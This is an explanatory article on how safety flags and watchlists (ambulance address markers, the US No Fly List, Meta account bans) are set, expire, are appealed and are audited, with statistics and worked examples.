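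After an incident, a crew member fills in a form, recording the exact words of any abuse, whether an assault was clearly intentional, and whether drink, drugs or illness played a part. Control-room staff then put a temporary marker on the address to warn the next crew while the case awaits review. They normally mark the reported person's home, even if the incident happened elsewhere.

A panel meets once a month to confirm or reject the temporary markers. Its members include representatives of staff, patients and the police, and at least five must take part. They review the cases without seeing names. Their decision chart excludes abusive language that comes from pain or frustration, and directs cases with a medical cause, such as diabetes, towards a blue marker. If someone has abused a call handler, the service listens to the recording first, because poor service may have provoked the caller.

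When the panel confirms a red or amber marker, the service normally writes to the occupier. The letter gives the reason for the marker, explains how the service will respond to future emergency calls and mentions the right to appeal. The panel can withhold the letter if it would put someone in danger, but rarely does. If the marker is on the wrong household, the letter can reveal the mistake straight away. It can also reveal one resident's behaviour to another, a risk the service acknowledges. The letter goes out when the marker begins, so a tenant who moves in three months later doesn't receive it.

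Red and amber markers last six months, after which staff review them. If there have been no further incidents, a red marker becomes amber for another six months and then comes off. An amber marker can come off after its first six months. The service keeps a record of the incident itself to help with later decisions.

Appeals go to three people: the chair or vice-chair of the marking panel, an operational manager, and the official responsible for protecting patients' information. The service must acknowledge an appeal within two working days, and the three must consider any new evidence and decide within 21 days. A resident who is still unhappy can go to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. The process is quick by official standards, but one of the three people deciding the appeal comes from the panel that made the original decision.

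When there is a red marker, the control room passes on the warning, assesses the risk during the call, and asks for the police if the call shows they are needed. The crew then makes its own assessment, which must consider "both the potential risk and the nature of the emergency call", and decides whether to wait. Under this rule, a crew outside Yurek's home could have gone straight in without breaking protocol.

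South East Coast Ambulance Service admits that marking addresses instead of individuals may harm other people, but says it has few alternatives. London Ambulance Service's *Procedure for the Maintenance of the Location Alert Register* (2017) requires staff who propose an entry to consider whether a delay in treatment could affect anyone else at the address, especially children and vulnerable adults. However, the control room requests the police for the two most serious categories, so London's entries have a stronger effect than a red marker.

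A third English service, East of England, lets its flags lapse after 12 months if staff report nothing new. In *Ensuring staff safety*, a notice to the service's employees, Wright attributes this limit to the Data Protection Act 1998. But the Act, which barred organisations from keeping personal data longer than necessary, set no number of months, and the three services adopted different rules under it.

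The last column of this table assumes that a quarter of flagged households move each year.

| Service | How long a flag lasts | What happens then | Chance the person is still there at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle police | One month to three years | The note ends | 98% to 42% |
| Seattle Fire | One year, with a check after each visit | It lapses unless someone renews it | 75% |
| South East Coast Ambulance Service, red | Six months | It becomes amber for six months, then comes off | 87%, then 75% |
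| London Ambulance Service, violence and serious threats | At most a year between reviews | A manager checks that it is still relevant | 75% |
| East of England | One year | It lapses unless there has been another incident | 75% |

### What flags predict: the Peel Region study

These rules are of little use if flags do not identify dangerous people. Mausz, Piquette and colleagues (2024), in *Hazard Flagging as a Risk Mitigation Strategy*, tested whether they do in Peel Region, an area of 1.5 million people in Ontario, Canada. The region's paramedics had a new form for reporting violence, from verbal abuse to assault. A supervisor reviewed each report within 24 hours and could flag the patient's home address if more violence seemed likely. The flag expired after a year. Crews sent to a flagged address decided for themselves whether to ask for the police, a supervisor or more paramedics.

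The researchers reviewed 13 months from February 2021, in which paramedics attended 119,683 emergency calls and filed 502 violence reports. Supervisors created flags for 99 of these reports (20%). Often they had no home address to flag, because the incident had happened in a public place or the patient had no permanent home. In other cases they judged the risk low, or thought that dementia, drink or a medical problem explained the behaviour.

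The team then compared repeat violence among flagged and unflagged patients, using the 413 cases with complete data. The odds were 6.21 times as high for flagged patients (95% confidence interval 2.29 to 16.87). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 3% of unflagged patients were violent again, an odds ratio of 6.21 would mean that about 16% of flagged patients were too, with an interval from 7% to 34%. One patient accounted for 12 reports, but excluding that patient only reduced the ratio to 5.59.

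The result is good evidence that supervisors could predict who would be violent again. Some of the difference may arise because crews that have heard a warning are more likely to report borderline incidents, but that is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

The ratio is much weaker evidence about whether flags protect anyone. Supervisors had chosen to flag the people they expected to be violent, so a difference would appear even if the flags had no effect. For the same reason, the ratio doesn't show that flags provoke violence. To measure protection, researchers would have to compare similar patients with and without flags, and count injuries. Mausz and colleagues had no data on how crews changed their approach after a warning, or on whether this prevented injuries. In eight cases dispatchers had failed to pass on an existing flag, which shows that warnings can get lost. But all eight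 ended in a violence report, so they can't show how often an unwarned crew would have met no violence.

The study also provides no evidence about people like Yurek. The researchers followed patients by an identification code, but the flags were on addresses, so a harmless new tenant at an address with an old flag would not have shown up as an error. The study lasted only a month longer than a flag does, which is too short to compare expiry periods.

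Even a perfect system of address flags would miss many attacks. Half of the physical and sexual assaults in Peel happened away from private homes, and assaults that injured paramedics were especially likely to happen elsewhere. South East Coast marks the attacker's home, which would cover some of these cases but would also put warnings on homes where no incident has ever occurred.

### The paramedics' case, and when to wait

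Paramedics have good reason to want a warning. Mausz and colleagues cite a ten-year review in which American emergency medical workers were about six times as likely as the general population to lose work time to injuries from violence. In Peel, 37% of active paramedics reported violence during the 13 months, 19% reported an assault and 6% suffered a physical injury. Violence also contributes to post-traumatic stress and burnout, and a service that loses staff has fewer crews to send to patients. According to KIRO 7's *Family of man who died after delayed medic response*, even Lindquist accepts the need for a list, though he objects to one that nobody updates.

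The flags also carry useful information. Paramedics in Peel filed a violence report for about 0.4% of all calls, but for 12% of later visits to flagged patients. A crew that sees a flag can call for help early, keep a clear way out or have a second ambulance nearby.

But a 12% chance of violence doesn't justify waiting on every call. Only 9% of the reports in Peel involved a physical injury to a paramedic. If the same share applies to flagged patients, a visit to one carries about a 1% risk of injury. In a cardiac arrest, a wait that lowers the patient's chance of survival by 15 percentage points would do more harm than going straight in, even if every one of those injuries were fatal. For a sprained ankle, the same wait does almost no harm, so a 1% risk is reason enough to let the police go first.

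This estimate is rough. Peel's crews already had the warnings and may have avoided injuries because of them, so the risk without precautions could be higher. The estimate is also an average, and a few patients are far more dangerous than the rest. Suppose a man has threatened to shoot the next crew, and there is a one in five chance that he would kill both medics. The expected loss is then 0.4 lives, and the crew should wait even during a cardiac arrest, particularly because they couldn't treat anyone if he killed them.

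A note therefore has to give the type of danger, its date and the person's name, rather than just "history of threats", so that the dispatcher can weigh it against the emergency. The Peel flags were also too vague. The violence reports there included both a confused care-home resident with a history of biting staff and someone with weapons who was threatening to provoke the police into shooting. The researchers recommend grading flags by how likely further violence is and how badly someone could get hurt.

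### When a true warning expires

Every expiry date will remove some warnings that are still true. If a quarter of flagged households move each year, a one-year limit deletes three notes about people who still live at the address for every one about someone who has left. Wright told East of England's staff that once a flag disappears, a colleague could walk into abuse or violence without warning. She urged them to report every incident, even at addresses already flagged, because the service would otherwise have no grounds for keeping the flag.

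Expiry also benefits crews. London Ambulance Service warns that entries about people who pose no real threat undermine the rest of its register. If most warnings turn out to be false, paramedics are likely to start ignoring them, a problem known as alert fatigue.

A year without a new report may mean that the person has calmed down, or only that nobody has called an ambulance. Suppose half of all flagged people remain dangerous and are violent on 24% of visits, while the other half are never violent again, which gives the 12% average seen in Peel. The chance that a flagged person is still dangerous then falls from 50% to 43% after one calm visit and to 20% after five. If no crew has visited, it stays at 50%. A reviewer deciding whether to renew a flag therefore needs to know how many times crews have visited since the last incident and whether the person still lives at the address.

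South East Coast's step from red to amber is a good compromise for the cases in between. For another six months, crews hear about the past trouble at the address, but under a milder marker. The incident stays on record after the marker is gone, so the panel can refer to it if the same person attacks someone later.

A flag can also lapse because it works. If a police escort keeps every visit calm, crews have nothing to report and the flag expires. Crews can help prevent this by recording whether police escorted them, so that reviewers give less weight to calm visits where police were present.

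## Telling people they are flagged and hearing appeals

An expiry date eventually removes a wrong flag, but someone who can't fly or has lost a business account needs it removed sooner. The flagged person often knows something the operator doesn't, for example that the violent tenant left in March or that a hacker was using the account. In an appeal, they can tell someone who is able to change the record.

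### What an appeal needs

| Element | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Notice that a flag exists | The person doesn't appeal, and may blame bad luck or the wrong organisation |
| A reason specific enough to answer | The person can only deny everything, and may leave out the one fact that would settle the matter |
| A reviewer who did not make the first decision | The reviewer repeats the original mistake, or defends it |
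| A deadline | The case waits behind newer work while the flag stays in force |
| Interim relief, meaning a milder restriction during the review | The person wins after the job or the customers have gone |
| A correction that reaches every copy | Another system stops the person again |

The reason given for a flag is specific enough if an innocent person could rebut it. Nobody can rebut "suspected of fraud", but if a bank tells a customer that their account received £900 from a hacked account on 3 March, the customer can show that the money was for a bicycle they sold. The bank doesn't have to reveal how it spotted the payment.

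A second reviewer is useful only if the second review can reach a different result. If two reviewers each miss 20% of wrong flags, and miss them independently, 4% survive both reviews. If the second reviewer reads the same file and follows the same rules, as Michigan's staff did, the share may stay close to 20%. An appeal panel that overlaps with the original panel, like South East Coast Ambulance Service's, has a milder form of this problem.

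As with fraud holds, the longer a review takes, the more a restriction harms an innocent person. A milder restriction often keeps most of the protection. For example, a platform could let a suspended user read messages and download photographs but not post, and an airport could search a traveller thoroughly instead of turning them away.

### The stages of DHS TRIP

Travellers who have trouble at US airports or borders can complain to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP), which TSA runs. If a complaint involves the terrorist watchlist, the Threat Screening Center reviews the person's record with the agencies that hold the underlying information.

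The traveller then gets a letter, which according to GAO may state that the government has made the necessary changes to the traveller's records and may include a redress number for future bookings. The letter normally doesn't reveal whether the traveller was on the list, so an innocent person may never learn whether the problem was a bad entry or a name similar to one on the list.

US citizens and permanent residents who couldn't board a flight because they are on the No Fly List can go through two more stages of review. In stage two, they can ask the government to confirm their status and, "where possible", give its reasons. They can then respond with their own evidence. In stage three, the head of TSA can remove or downgrade the listing, keep it, or send the case back to the screening centre to reconsider.

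The third stage gives the decision to someone outside the agency that nominated the person, which is a strength. The obvious weakness is the lack of deadlines. In March 2025 GAO recommended that the agencies set overall time frames for handling these complaints, but they had not done so by August.

DHS TRIP also covers only travel, so people can't use it to complain about a frozen bank account. Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*, a critique of a report by the US government's privacy and civil liberties board, notes that some people believe their bank froze their account because they were listed.

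### The results of 289 complaints

US citizens and permanent residents sent DHS TRIP about 20,000 inquiries between 7 December 2021 and 30 September 2023. Most had nothing to do with the watchlist. Some came from people whom airport staff had picked at random for a search. GAO found 289 that did concern it:

| Outcome | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
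| Never on it, but mistaken for someone who was | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less restrictive subset | 9 | 3% |

Of the 289 complaints, 118 (41%) led to some correction. That share is not the watchlist's error rate, partly because 21 of the people who complained were not on the list. Of the 268 who were, 97 (36%) came off or moved down.

Those 268 are also a small and unusual group, only about 4% or 5% of the roughly 6,000 Americans the privacy board estimated were on the watchlist. If every other listing was sound, the 97 changes would mean an error rate of 1.6%. If the complainants were typical, the rate would be 36%, and more than 2,000 Americans would be on the list, or too high on it, without good reason. We can't tell from these figures where the true rate lies between the two. Innocent people may be more likely to complain, which would make 36% too high for the whole list. But many listed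 people don't know they have anything to complain about, and some of their entries may have gone unchecked for years.

The result of an appeal doesn't prove whether the original entry was right. An entry may be removed because the person has since broken off contact with a suspect. A reviewer who has only the government's file will tend to confirm the entry, and most complainants couldn't add anything useful because they didn't know what the file contained.

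Very few people reached the stages where they could find out. Nine people asked for the reasons behind a No Fly listing during this period. The government downgraded one, and the other eight were still waiting when the period ended. One person took a case to the head of TSA and stayed on the list.

### Latif, Chebli and Fikre

Until 2015, the US government would not confirm that someone was on the No Fly List, even after turning them away at the gate. A group of US citizens and permanent residents, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union, challenged this in *Latif v. Holder*. In June 2014, a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the redress process violated their constitutional right to due process. She found a high risk of error because people could not correct evidence they had never heard about, and she ordered the government to give them notice and a chance to respond.

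The government added the second and third stages of DHS TRIP in response to that ruling. A federal appeals court accepted the new process in 2019, later in the same case, although the government had withheld some of its reasons for listing the plaintiffs. People therefore have a right to know whether they are on the No Fly List, but a right to only part of the explanation.

The ACLU's *Chebli v. Kable* describes how little explanation or chance to respond a flagged person may get in practice. Ahmad Chebli, an engineer and US citizen in Michigan, says that FBI agents accused him in 2018 of links to a terrorist group and pressed him to become an informant. He refused, and that December the government confirmed that he was on the No Fly List. He spent more than two years in the redress process without receiving a reason, any evidence or a hearing. During that time he couldn't fly to see relatives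 or make the pilgrimage to Mecca.

The ACLU sued on his behalf in April 2021, and the government removed him from the list ten days later. GAO describes an informal policy that may explain the speed. When the screening centre learns that someone with a watchlist complaint has sued, it gives the relevant agencies ten days to send any new information. The matching ten days could be a coincidence, and the government may have removed him to avoid a ruling. But if it could decide within ten days of the lawsuit, it is hard to see why his complaint had taken two years.

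Only Chebli's side has given an account of why the FBI listed him. The Department of Homeland Security wrote that he "no longer satisfies the criteria", which leaves open whether he ever did. He then withdrew the suit, so no court examined the listing.

The same letter included a promise not to put him back on the list "based on currently available information". Three years later the Supreme Court considered a nearly identical promise in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, said FBI agents had offered to take him off the list if he informed on members of his mosque in Portland, Oregon. The government removed him in 2016, during his lawsuit, and argued that the court had nothing left to decide.

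The court unanimously disagreed. The promise did not rule out listing him again if he did the same things in future, such as attending a particular mosque, so his case could continue. The justices did not decide whether his listing had been lawful. Since *Fikre*, the government has found it harder to end a lawsuit by quietly removing the plaintiff from the list, which corrects one person's record without changing the practice that produced it.

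### The case for secrecy

The government says it does not tell people they are on the watchlist because disclosure could reveal the sources and methods behind an investigation, and could prompt a suspect to change behaviour, avoid detection or destroy evidence.

There is a good argument for not telling people they are listed if they have no idea that anyone is watching them. If anybody could ask and get a truthful answer, a group planning an attack could have all its members ask and then choose attackers from those who weren't listed. Even a refusal to answer would reveal that a member was listed if everyone else received a plain "no".

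The argument is much weaker when the airline has already refused to carry the person. The government has confirmed No Fly listings to such people since 2015, which suggests it considers the drawbacks acceptable.

People on the Selectee List, who can fly after a more thorough search, fall in between. One search is weak evidence of being listed, because airports also pick passengers at random. But if random selection caught 5% of passengers, an unlisted traveller would have about a one in 3 million chance of being picked five times in a row, so a suspect who flies often will work out that they are listed. An innocent person can work this out too, but still gets no official confirmation and no reasons to contest. The privacy board recommended telling Americans that they are on the Selectee List if they have had repeated extra screening and have filed a complaint. This would reveal little that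 a frequent flyer couldn't already guess.

The reasons for a flag are harder to disclose than the flag itself, because a single date or place can identify an informant. The board suggested that the government consider letting lawyers with security clearance see the classified evidence. These lawyers could point out a weak source or a misread form, but they couldn't ask the client about a secret allegation, so they might miss an innocent explanation. This would still be better than having only officials check the file, since it was Rahinah Ibrahim's lawyers who exposed the wrongly ticked boxes.

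### Meta's bans and its AI reviewers

Social media companies have less reason for secrecy than an intelligence agency, but their users describe many of the same problems. In March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would use AI more, and outside contractors less, to enforce its rules (Meta, 2026). Constantin, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that AI was also to handle appeals, and that Meta later laid off thousands of staff, including some who did this work. According to Social Media Today, Meta's moderation staff for the EU fell from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900 by its next report.

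Camille Hanson, who teaches English online from Portugal with her husband, lost accounts with nearly a million followers that month. Meta accused her of fraud and deception. A week after she appealed, it rejected the appeal and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

*Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human after killing* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports a similar case in Toronto, where Jasmine Ault, a marketing consultant, lost her accounts without warning and could reach only chatbots. According to *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026), Meta closed her appeal within minutes and told her only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". She paid $14.99 for a subscription that she thought would let her talk to a human, but she reached another chatbot. Nobody outside Meta knows whether she broke a rule.

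Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), however, says that teams of human experts make the final decision on appeals against account bans. This is hard to reconcile with an appeal that closes in minutes, unless people review only some appeals or spend very little time on each. Meta could clarify this by publishing how many appeals people review and how long they spend on each.

A spokesman for Meta told the Times that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. If that is right, the tools help both wrongly banned users and people who would otherwise encounter scammers. But Meta did not give the human staff's error rate, so the 13% reduction could mean a drop from 15% to 13% or from 1% to 0.87%.

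The figure also covers only first decisions, not appeals. Suppose human moderators wrongly ban 1,000 people, all of them appeal, and a fresh reviewer reinstates 60%. That leaves 400 people wrongly banned. An AI tool that makes 13% fewer errors would wrongly ban 870, but if they all appeal and a similar tool reinstates only 20%, 696 remain banned. These rates are invented, but a real comparison would have to include appeals.

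Meta said, though, that its older tools had made all five of the bans the Times raised, so these cases aren't evidence against the new tools. 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a fuller Chinese summary of the same investigation, reports what Meta found when it checked the five accounts. It had banned two by mistake, including the Hansons', and one for good reason, and hackers had taken over the other two.

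One of the hacked accounts belonged to a group run by Athenia Rodney, who organises events in New York for Juneteenth, the holiday marking the end of American slavery. Meta had banned her over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney, who lives in Atlanta, searched the group's photographs for anything that might have triggered the ban and found nothing. Then she remembered a warning about logins from Seattle and Singapore. She sent identity documents, complained to regulators and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got her accounts back only after the Times intervened.

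Meta maintained that the ban was correct because the hackers had broken its child safety rules. It was correct in the sense that the account had been used to break the rules, but Rodney hadn't broken them. A reviewer who asks only whether the account broke a rule will always uphold a ban like this. The appeal form has to let people explain what happened, and someone has to check the login records when they do.

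### The Oversight Board's account case

In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, concluded that an appeal is not effective if it puts the same decision through the same automated process. This was the board's first case about a permanent ban, and more than 750 people sent in comments that met its terms. Many did not understand why they had lost their accounts, and some described appeals that failed within moments. The board wants users to be able to give written reasons and humans to review the difficult cases.

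People who report a danger also need a working appeal. The ban before the board was justified, because an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta missed the threats at its first review and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. She needed those contacts much as Rodney needed a newspaper to get a harmless account restored, and as the developer whom Google locked out needed a viral post.

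### Appeal rights in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to most online platforms since February 2024, requires several parts of a good appeals process. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must explain which facts and which rule it relied on, whether it used automation, and how the user can object. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform for free. The platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) is a written question to the European Commission about how it enforces this ban.

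Users can also take the dispute to an independent body, usually free of charge. Eder, Russo and colleagues count nine such bodies in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Each normally has up to 90 days to decide. The Hansons live in an EU country, so they could have gone to one regardless of what Meta told them in its last message.

Platforms seem to neglect their duty to give reasons more than any other. According to heise online's *DSA Report*, the German regulator received 2,033 complaints about possible breaches of the Digital Services Act in 2025, and users mainly objected to poor explanations for account suspensions and removed posts. The Act also has gaps, since it doesn't require platforms to restore an account while a dispute is pending or to follow an outside body's decision. They only have to engage with it in good faith.

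### Overturn rates

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives the total number of complaints to platforms since the Act took effect. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of the largest outside appeals bodies from April 2025 to March 2026.

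| Who reviewed the decision | Decisions reviewed | Went against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms, first two years | 165 million | 30% |
| Platforms, second half of 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
| All outside bodies, second half of 2025 | 7,770 | 85% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw the content | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, account suspensions it could review | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

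Much of the 85% probably reflects platforms' failure to send the disputed material. When a platform doesn't send it within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe can decide for the user by default, and it did so in 7,378 of its roughly 10,300 cases. Platforms lost 88% of its cases if those defaults are included, but 59% of the cases in which someone looked at the content.

Account suspensions were the worst affected. Users submitted more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram suspensions, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. In some cases the platforms told the centre that they could not find the post behind a ban. If that is true, their staff could not have reviewed those bans properly either.

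Michigan treated silence from the accused as proof of fraud. It is fairer to count silence against the platform, as happens here, but doing so has very little effect on the platform because the decision isn't binding. At User Rights, a German dispute body where Eder and Russo work, the final outcome matched the body's recommendation in almost 90% of TikTok cases and about 13% of cases on Meta's platforms.

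Appeals Centre Europe also hears from people who want a post taken down. It found against the platforms in 63% of the cases where they had left reported content up, compared with 52% where they had removed something. Campaign groups picked many of the reported posts because they looked like clear violations, so the 63% is not an error rate, just as the 41% for the watchlist is not. It does show that a platform that responded to wrongful bans by simply enforcing less would leave up even more content that it should remove.

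Restoring a post may not undo all the effects of removing it. When the centre found that TikTok had wrongly suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, it recommended restoring the video and deleting the "strike" on the user's record. TikTok did both. Otherwise the strike would have counted towards the user's next ban, even though TikTok had admitted the mistake.

### Guilty people who appeal and innocent people who don't

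Real offenders appeal too, and they have good reason to if appealing is free. A user in the Netherlands asked Appeals Centre Europe to reverse a TikTok ban imposed for a post that praised throwing a brick into someone's flat. The centre reviewed the post and upheld the ban.

Suppose a platform bans 10,000 accounts, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 30% of the innocent users and 10% of the guilty ones appeal, reviewers get 300 justified appeals and 900 unjustified ones. If they grant 80% of the justified appeals and 5% of the unjustified ones, they restore 240 accounts correctly and 45 by mistake. They have then overturned about 24% of the bans they reviewed, although only 10% of all bans were wrong, and 760 innocent users are still banned.

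Now suppose the guilty users learn that appealing is free and 90% of them do it. Reviewers receive 8,100 unjustified appeals and wrongly restore 405 accounts. The overturn rate drops to 8%, although the platform's first decisions are as inaccurate as before. A low overturn rate can therefore result from accurate decisions or from many unjustified appeals.

YouTube may have the second problem. It reversed only 9.6% of complaints in the second half of 2025, and it imposed about 1.5 million suspensions on users for repeatedly filing "manifestly unfounded" ones, while all the other large platforms together imposed fewer than 140,000. Either YouTube attracts far more abuse or it defines abuse more broadly, and the totals don't show which. Limiting repeat appeals is reasonable, since each hopeless appeal delays someone else's. But a block on appealing is itself a flag that can be wrong, so it should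 expire, and it shouldn't stop a person from contesting a new ban for a different reason.

Thieves can also use support systems to get into accounts. In May 2026, hackers exploited Meta's AI support chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. A support system that restores access to anyone with a plausible story will give some accounts to criminals, so proof of identity matters most when the owner has lost control of the account, as Rodney had. Interim relief needs similar care. Letting the man who threatened the journalist keep posting during an appeal would have been reckless, but a teacher accused of misleading advertising could have kept her page online with the payment links switched off.

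Innocent people who never appeal are harder to help. In the EU, platforms turned down nearly 28 million complaints in the second half of 2025, and outside bodies received about 15,000 disputes, roughly one for every 1,800 rejections. Many of the users who went no further were probably in the wrong or didn't care enough to continue. Others may not have known they could, and Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms do little to tell them.

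An operator can reach some of these people by using a successful appeal to find similar cases. If a reviewer finds that a faulty image match caused one ban, staff can search for every other ban based on that match and lift those too. Discord did this after its matching bug, and Michigan's reviewers did the same for people found to have committed fraud because they hadn't responded.

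## Auditing a list and retesting old entries

A successful appeal can help an operator find similar mistakes, but only of kinds that somebody has already contested. To estimate how many other entries are wrong, the operator has to check some that nobody has complained about.

### An audit in order

An audit starts with a count of entries by age and stated reason. The count requires no judgement about individual cases and often shows where the problems are, such as 400 entries with no reason, or 5,000 that came from another database on the same day. Some operators can't do even this count. For example, Seattle's fire department could not search its caution notes for the ones about people.

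The auditor then draws a random sample and checks each entry against its source, such as an incident report or court file. Some sources will have disappeared, and the auditor should count those entries separately instead of passing or failing them. If 170 entries out of 200 are correct, 20 are wrong and 10 have no surviving source, the error rate in the sample is between 10% and 15%.

Reviewers also miss errors. An auditor can estimate how many by mixing in some entries with deliberate mistakes. If the reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and find real errors in 10% of the genuine entries, the true error rate is probably closer to 17%.

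Checking flagged entries can't reveal dangers that the list missed, so the auditor also samples cases without a flag. The auditor then compares how often different groups are flagged and checks what happened to people when their flags set off alerts. An entry does harm only when it matches someone, and one on a weekly commuter may do harm every week, so the log of alerts is worth sampling as well as the list.

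### What a sample can show

Suppose an auditor checks 300 random entries and finds no errors. If 1% of the list were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 sound entries would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The clean sample is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below about 1%, but it doesn't show that the list is free of errors. In general, when a random sample of n entries contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n.

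If the sample does contain errors, the usual margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the error rate in the sample. With 20 errors in 200 entries, p is 10% and the margin is about 4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 6% and 14%. Halving the margin takes four times as many entries. The size of the list hardly matters, because a random sample of 200 entries gives about as precise an estimate for a list of two million as for one of 20,000.

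A simple random sample may include too few of the entries that most need checking. If 1,000 entries on a list of 10,000 are more than five years old, a sample of 200 will contain only about 20 of them. The auditor can instead draw 100 old entries and 100 newer ones, but then has to weight the results by each group's share of the list. If 40 of the old entries and 2 of the newer ones are wrong, the estimated error rate for the whole list is 10% of 40% plus 90% of 2%, or 5.8%. Without the weighting, it would come out as 42 out of 200, or 21%.

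Random sampling is a poor way to find missed dangers because they are rare. The hypothetical bank missed 100 frauds among the 989,110 payments it did not flag. A random sample of 1,000 of those payments would contain no fraud about nine times in ten, and the auditor might conclude that the system misses nothing. Auditors can learn more by checking payments that scored just below the alert threshold, or by starting from a separate record of known frauds, such as customers' reports, and counting how many the system flagged. Neither method finds a fraud that looked ordinary and that no customer noticed.

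### Why complaints and quiet records mislead

Complaints are easier to count than errors, but their number depends on how many people know they have been flagged. If a list has 500 wrong entries and its operator writes to everyone on it, 100 of the wrongly flagged people might complain. If the operator stops sending letters the next year, complaints might fall by 75%, to 25, even though the list is no more accurate.

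Successful appeals, such as the watchlist corrections, have the same defect. They also show little about missed dangers, because hardly anyone knows to appeal when a flag is missing.

When a flag changes a patient's treatment, the outcome doesn't show whether the flag was wrong, much as with a blocked payment. If a hospital's records list a patient as allergic to penicillin, doctors prescribe something else, so the patient has no allergic reaction whether or not the allergy is real.

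### The 2009 audit of the FBI's nominations

In *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009), the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General looked for errors in both directions. Its auditors examined case files in Los Angeles, Miami and Minneapolis and compared them with the watchlist. The results describe the FBI of 2006 to 2008, not the present one:

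| What the auditors checked | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the FBI had nominated the people it was investigating | 216 terrorism investigations | In 15%, it had left someone out |
| How quickly it nominated them | 95 new investigations | 78% were late, and those took 42 days on average |
| Whether agents added new details, such as passport numbers | 12 cases with new details | In 8 cases, they did not |
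| Whether people came off the list after a case closed | 85 closed cases | 72% came off late, after 60 days on average, and 8% were still on it against FBI policy |

To find people wrongly left off the list, the auditors started from the FBI's own investigations, a separate record of who should have been on it. In at least three cases where someone was missing from the list, a traveller with a matching name had entered the United States during the gap. Nine more people whose names matched late nominations had tried to cross the border at least ten times before the FBI listed those names. A matching name doesn't prove that the traveller was the same person, but border officers had lost the chance to check.

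The auditors obtained a list of 68,669 identities that came from the FBI and found that 35% of them, nearly 24,000, carried a case label that was out of date or unrelated to terrorism. An identity is a name or alias, so one person may have several. The 35% figure is what the audit is best known for, and the ACLU's *FBI Inspector General Reports 35 Percent Error Rate On Terror Watchlist* presented it as an error rate. But the label could be wrong when the listing was right, for instance if the FBI was still investigating someone under a case code it had since retired.

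The auditors then checked the 101 people in this group whose records came from one of the three offices. The FBI was still investigating 39 of them or could otherwise justify listing them. It removed 59 because it had closed their cases or could not explain why they should stay on the list. Of the other three, the National Counterterrorism Center wanted to keep one on the list, the FBI had already removed one on time, and one entry was a faulty data import.

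The 59 people had stayed on the list for an average of 1,112 days after their cases closed, or about three years. Two of them were dead. Screening staff had encountered ten of the others a total of 49 times.

If the same share of all the mislabelled identities was unjustified, about 14,000 of the 68,669, or 20%, should have come off the list. This is only a rough guess, because the auditors chose the three offices and the 101 people came from just 29 investigations. When an agent forgets to close out an investigation, everyone in it stays on the list, so these 101 people provide less evidence than 101 drawn separately. The guess also leaves out unjustified entries that were correctly labelled.

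Part of the cause was that agents had ten working days to nominate someone but no deadline for requesting a removal. They also disagreed about whether to send the removal form before or after headquarters approved closing the case. In August 2008 the FBI set a ten-day limit for removals too.

### Records without a reason or an owner

The auditors had a harder time with people the FBI had never investigated. Starting in 2002, the bureau collected fingerprints from military detainees in Afghanistan and later Iraq. One official estimated that its fingerprint division had nominated about 50,000 of these detainees to the watchlist. The division considered itself only a conduit for the Defense Department and did not review the nominations. Its officials had no clear answer when asked why the Defense Department did not submit them itself.

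Many of the division's nominations came with little or no information linking the person to terrorism, and the division had no regular process for updating or removing them. An auditor can't check such an entry against its source and may not know which agency to ask. The FBI's hostage rescue team, which also took fingerprints abroad, did not know that its work led to watchlist nominations.

The inspector general's questions led to some changes. In October 2008 the FBI's fingerprint division reported that the Defense Department would handle its own nominations from then on, and that the FBI would review the earlier ones. A follow-up audit in 2014 found some areas much improved, according to Courthouse News. But for people it was not investigating, the FBI still took about 78 days to remove someone once it had decided they posed no threat, and 44 business days to add someone to the no-fly list.

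### The oversight board's report and a bill for monthly audits

In January 2025, the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that the watchlist contained about 1.1 million people, fewer than 6,000 of whom were US citizens or permanent residents. The total in the 2009 audit was also 1.1 million, but that was a count of identities, which belonged to an estimated 400,000 people. The number of people on the list has therefore nearly tripled.

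The board advised the government to purge outdated records and develop measures of how well the list works. Useful measures would include the share of randomly chosen entries that still meet the criteria, and the time between the end of an investigation and the name's removal. A count of encounters would be less useful, since screening staff had 49 encounters with people who should not have been on the list.

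Agencies could check all 6,000 records of Americans on the list each year. At an hour per record, that would take three or four people. The other 1.1 million records would take several hundred people, so a random sample is more practical. But the board is in a poor position to press for any of this. It was down to one member by April 2026, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

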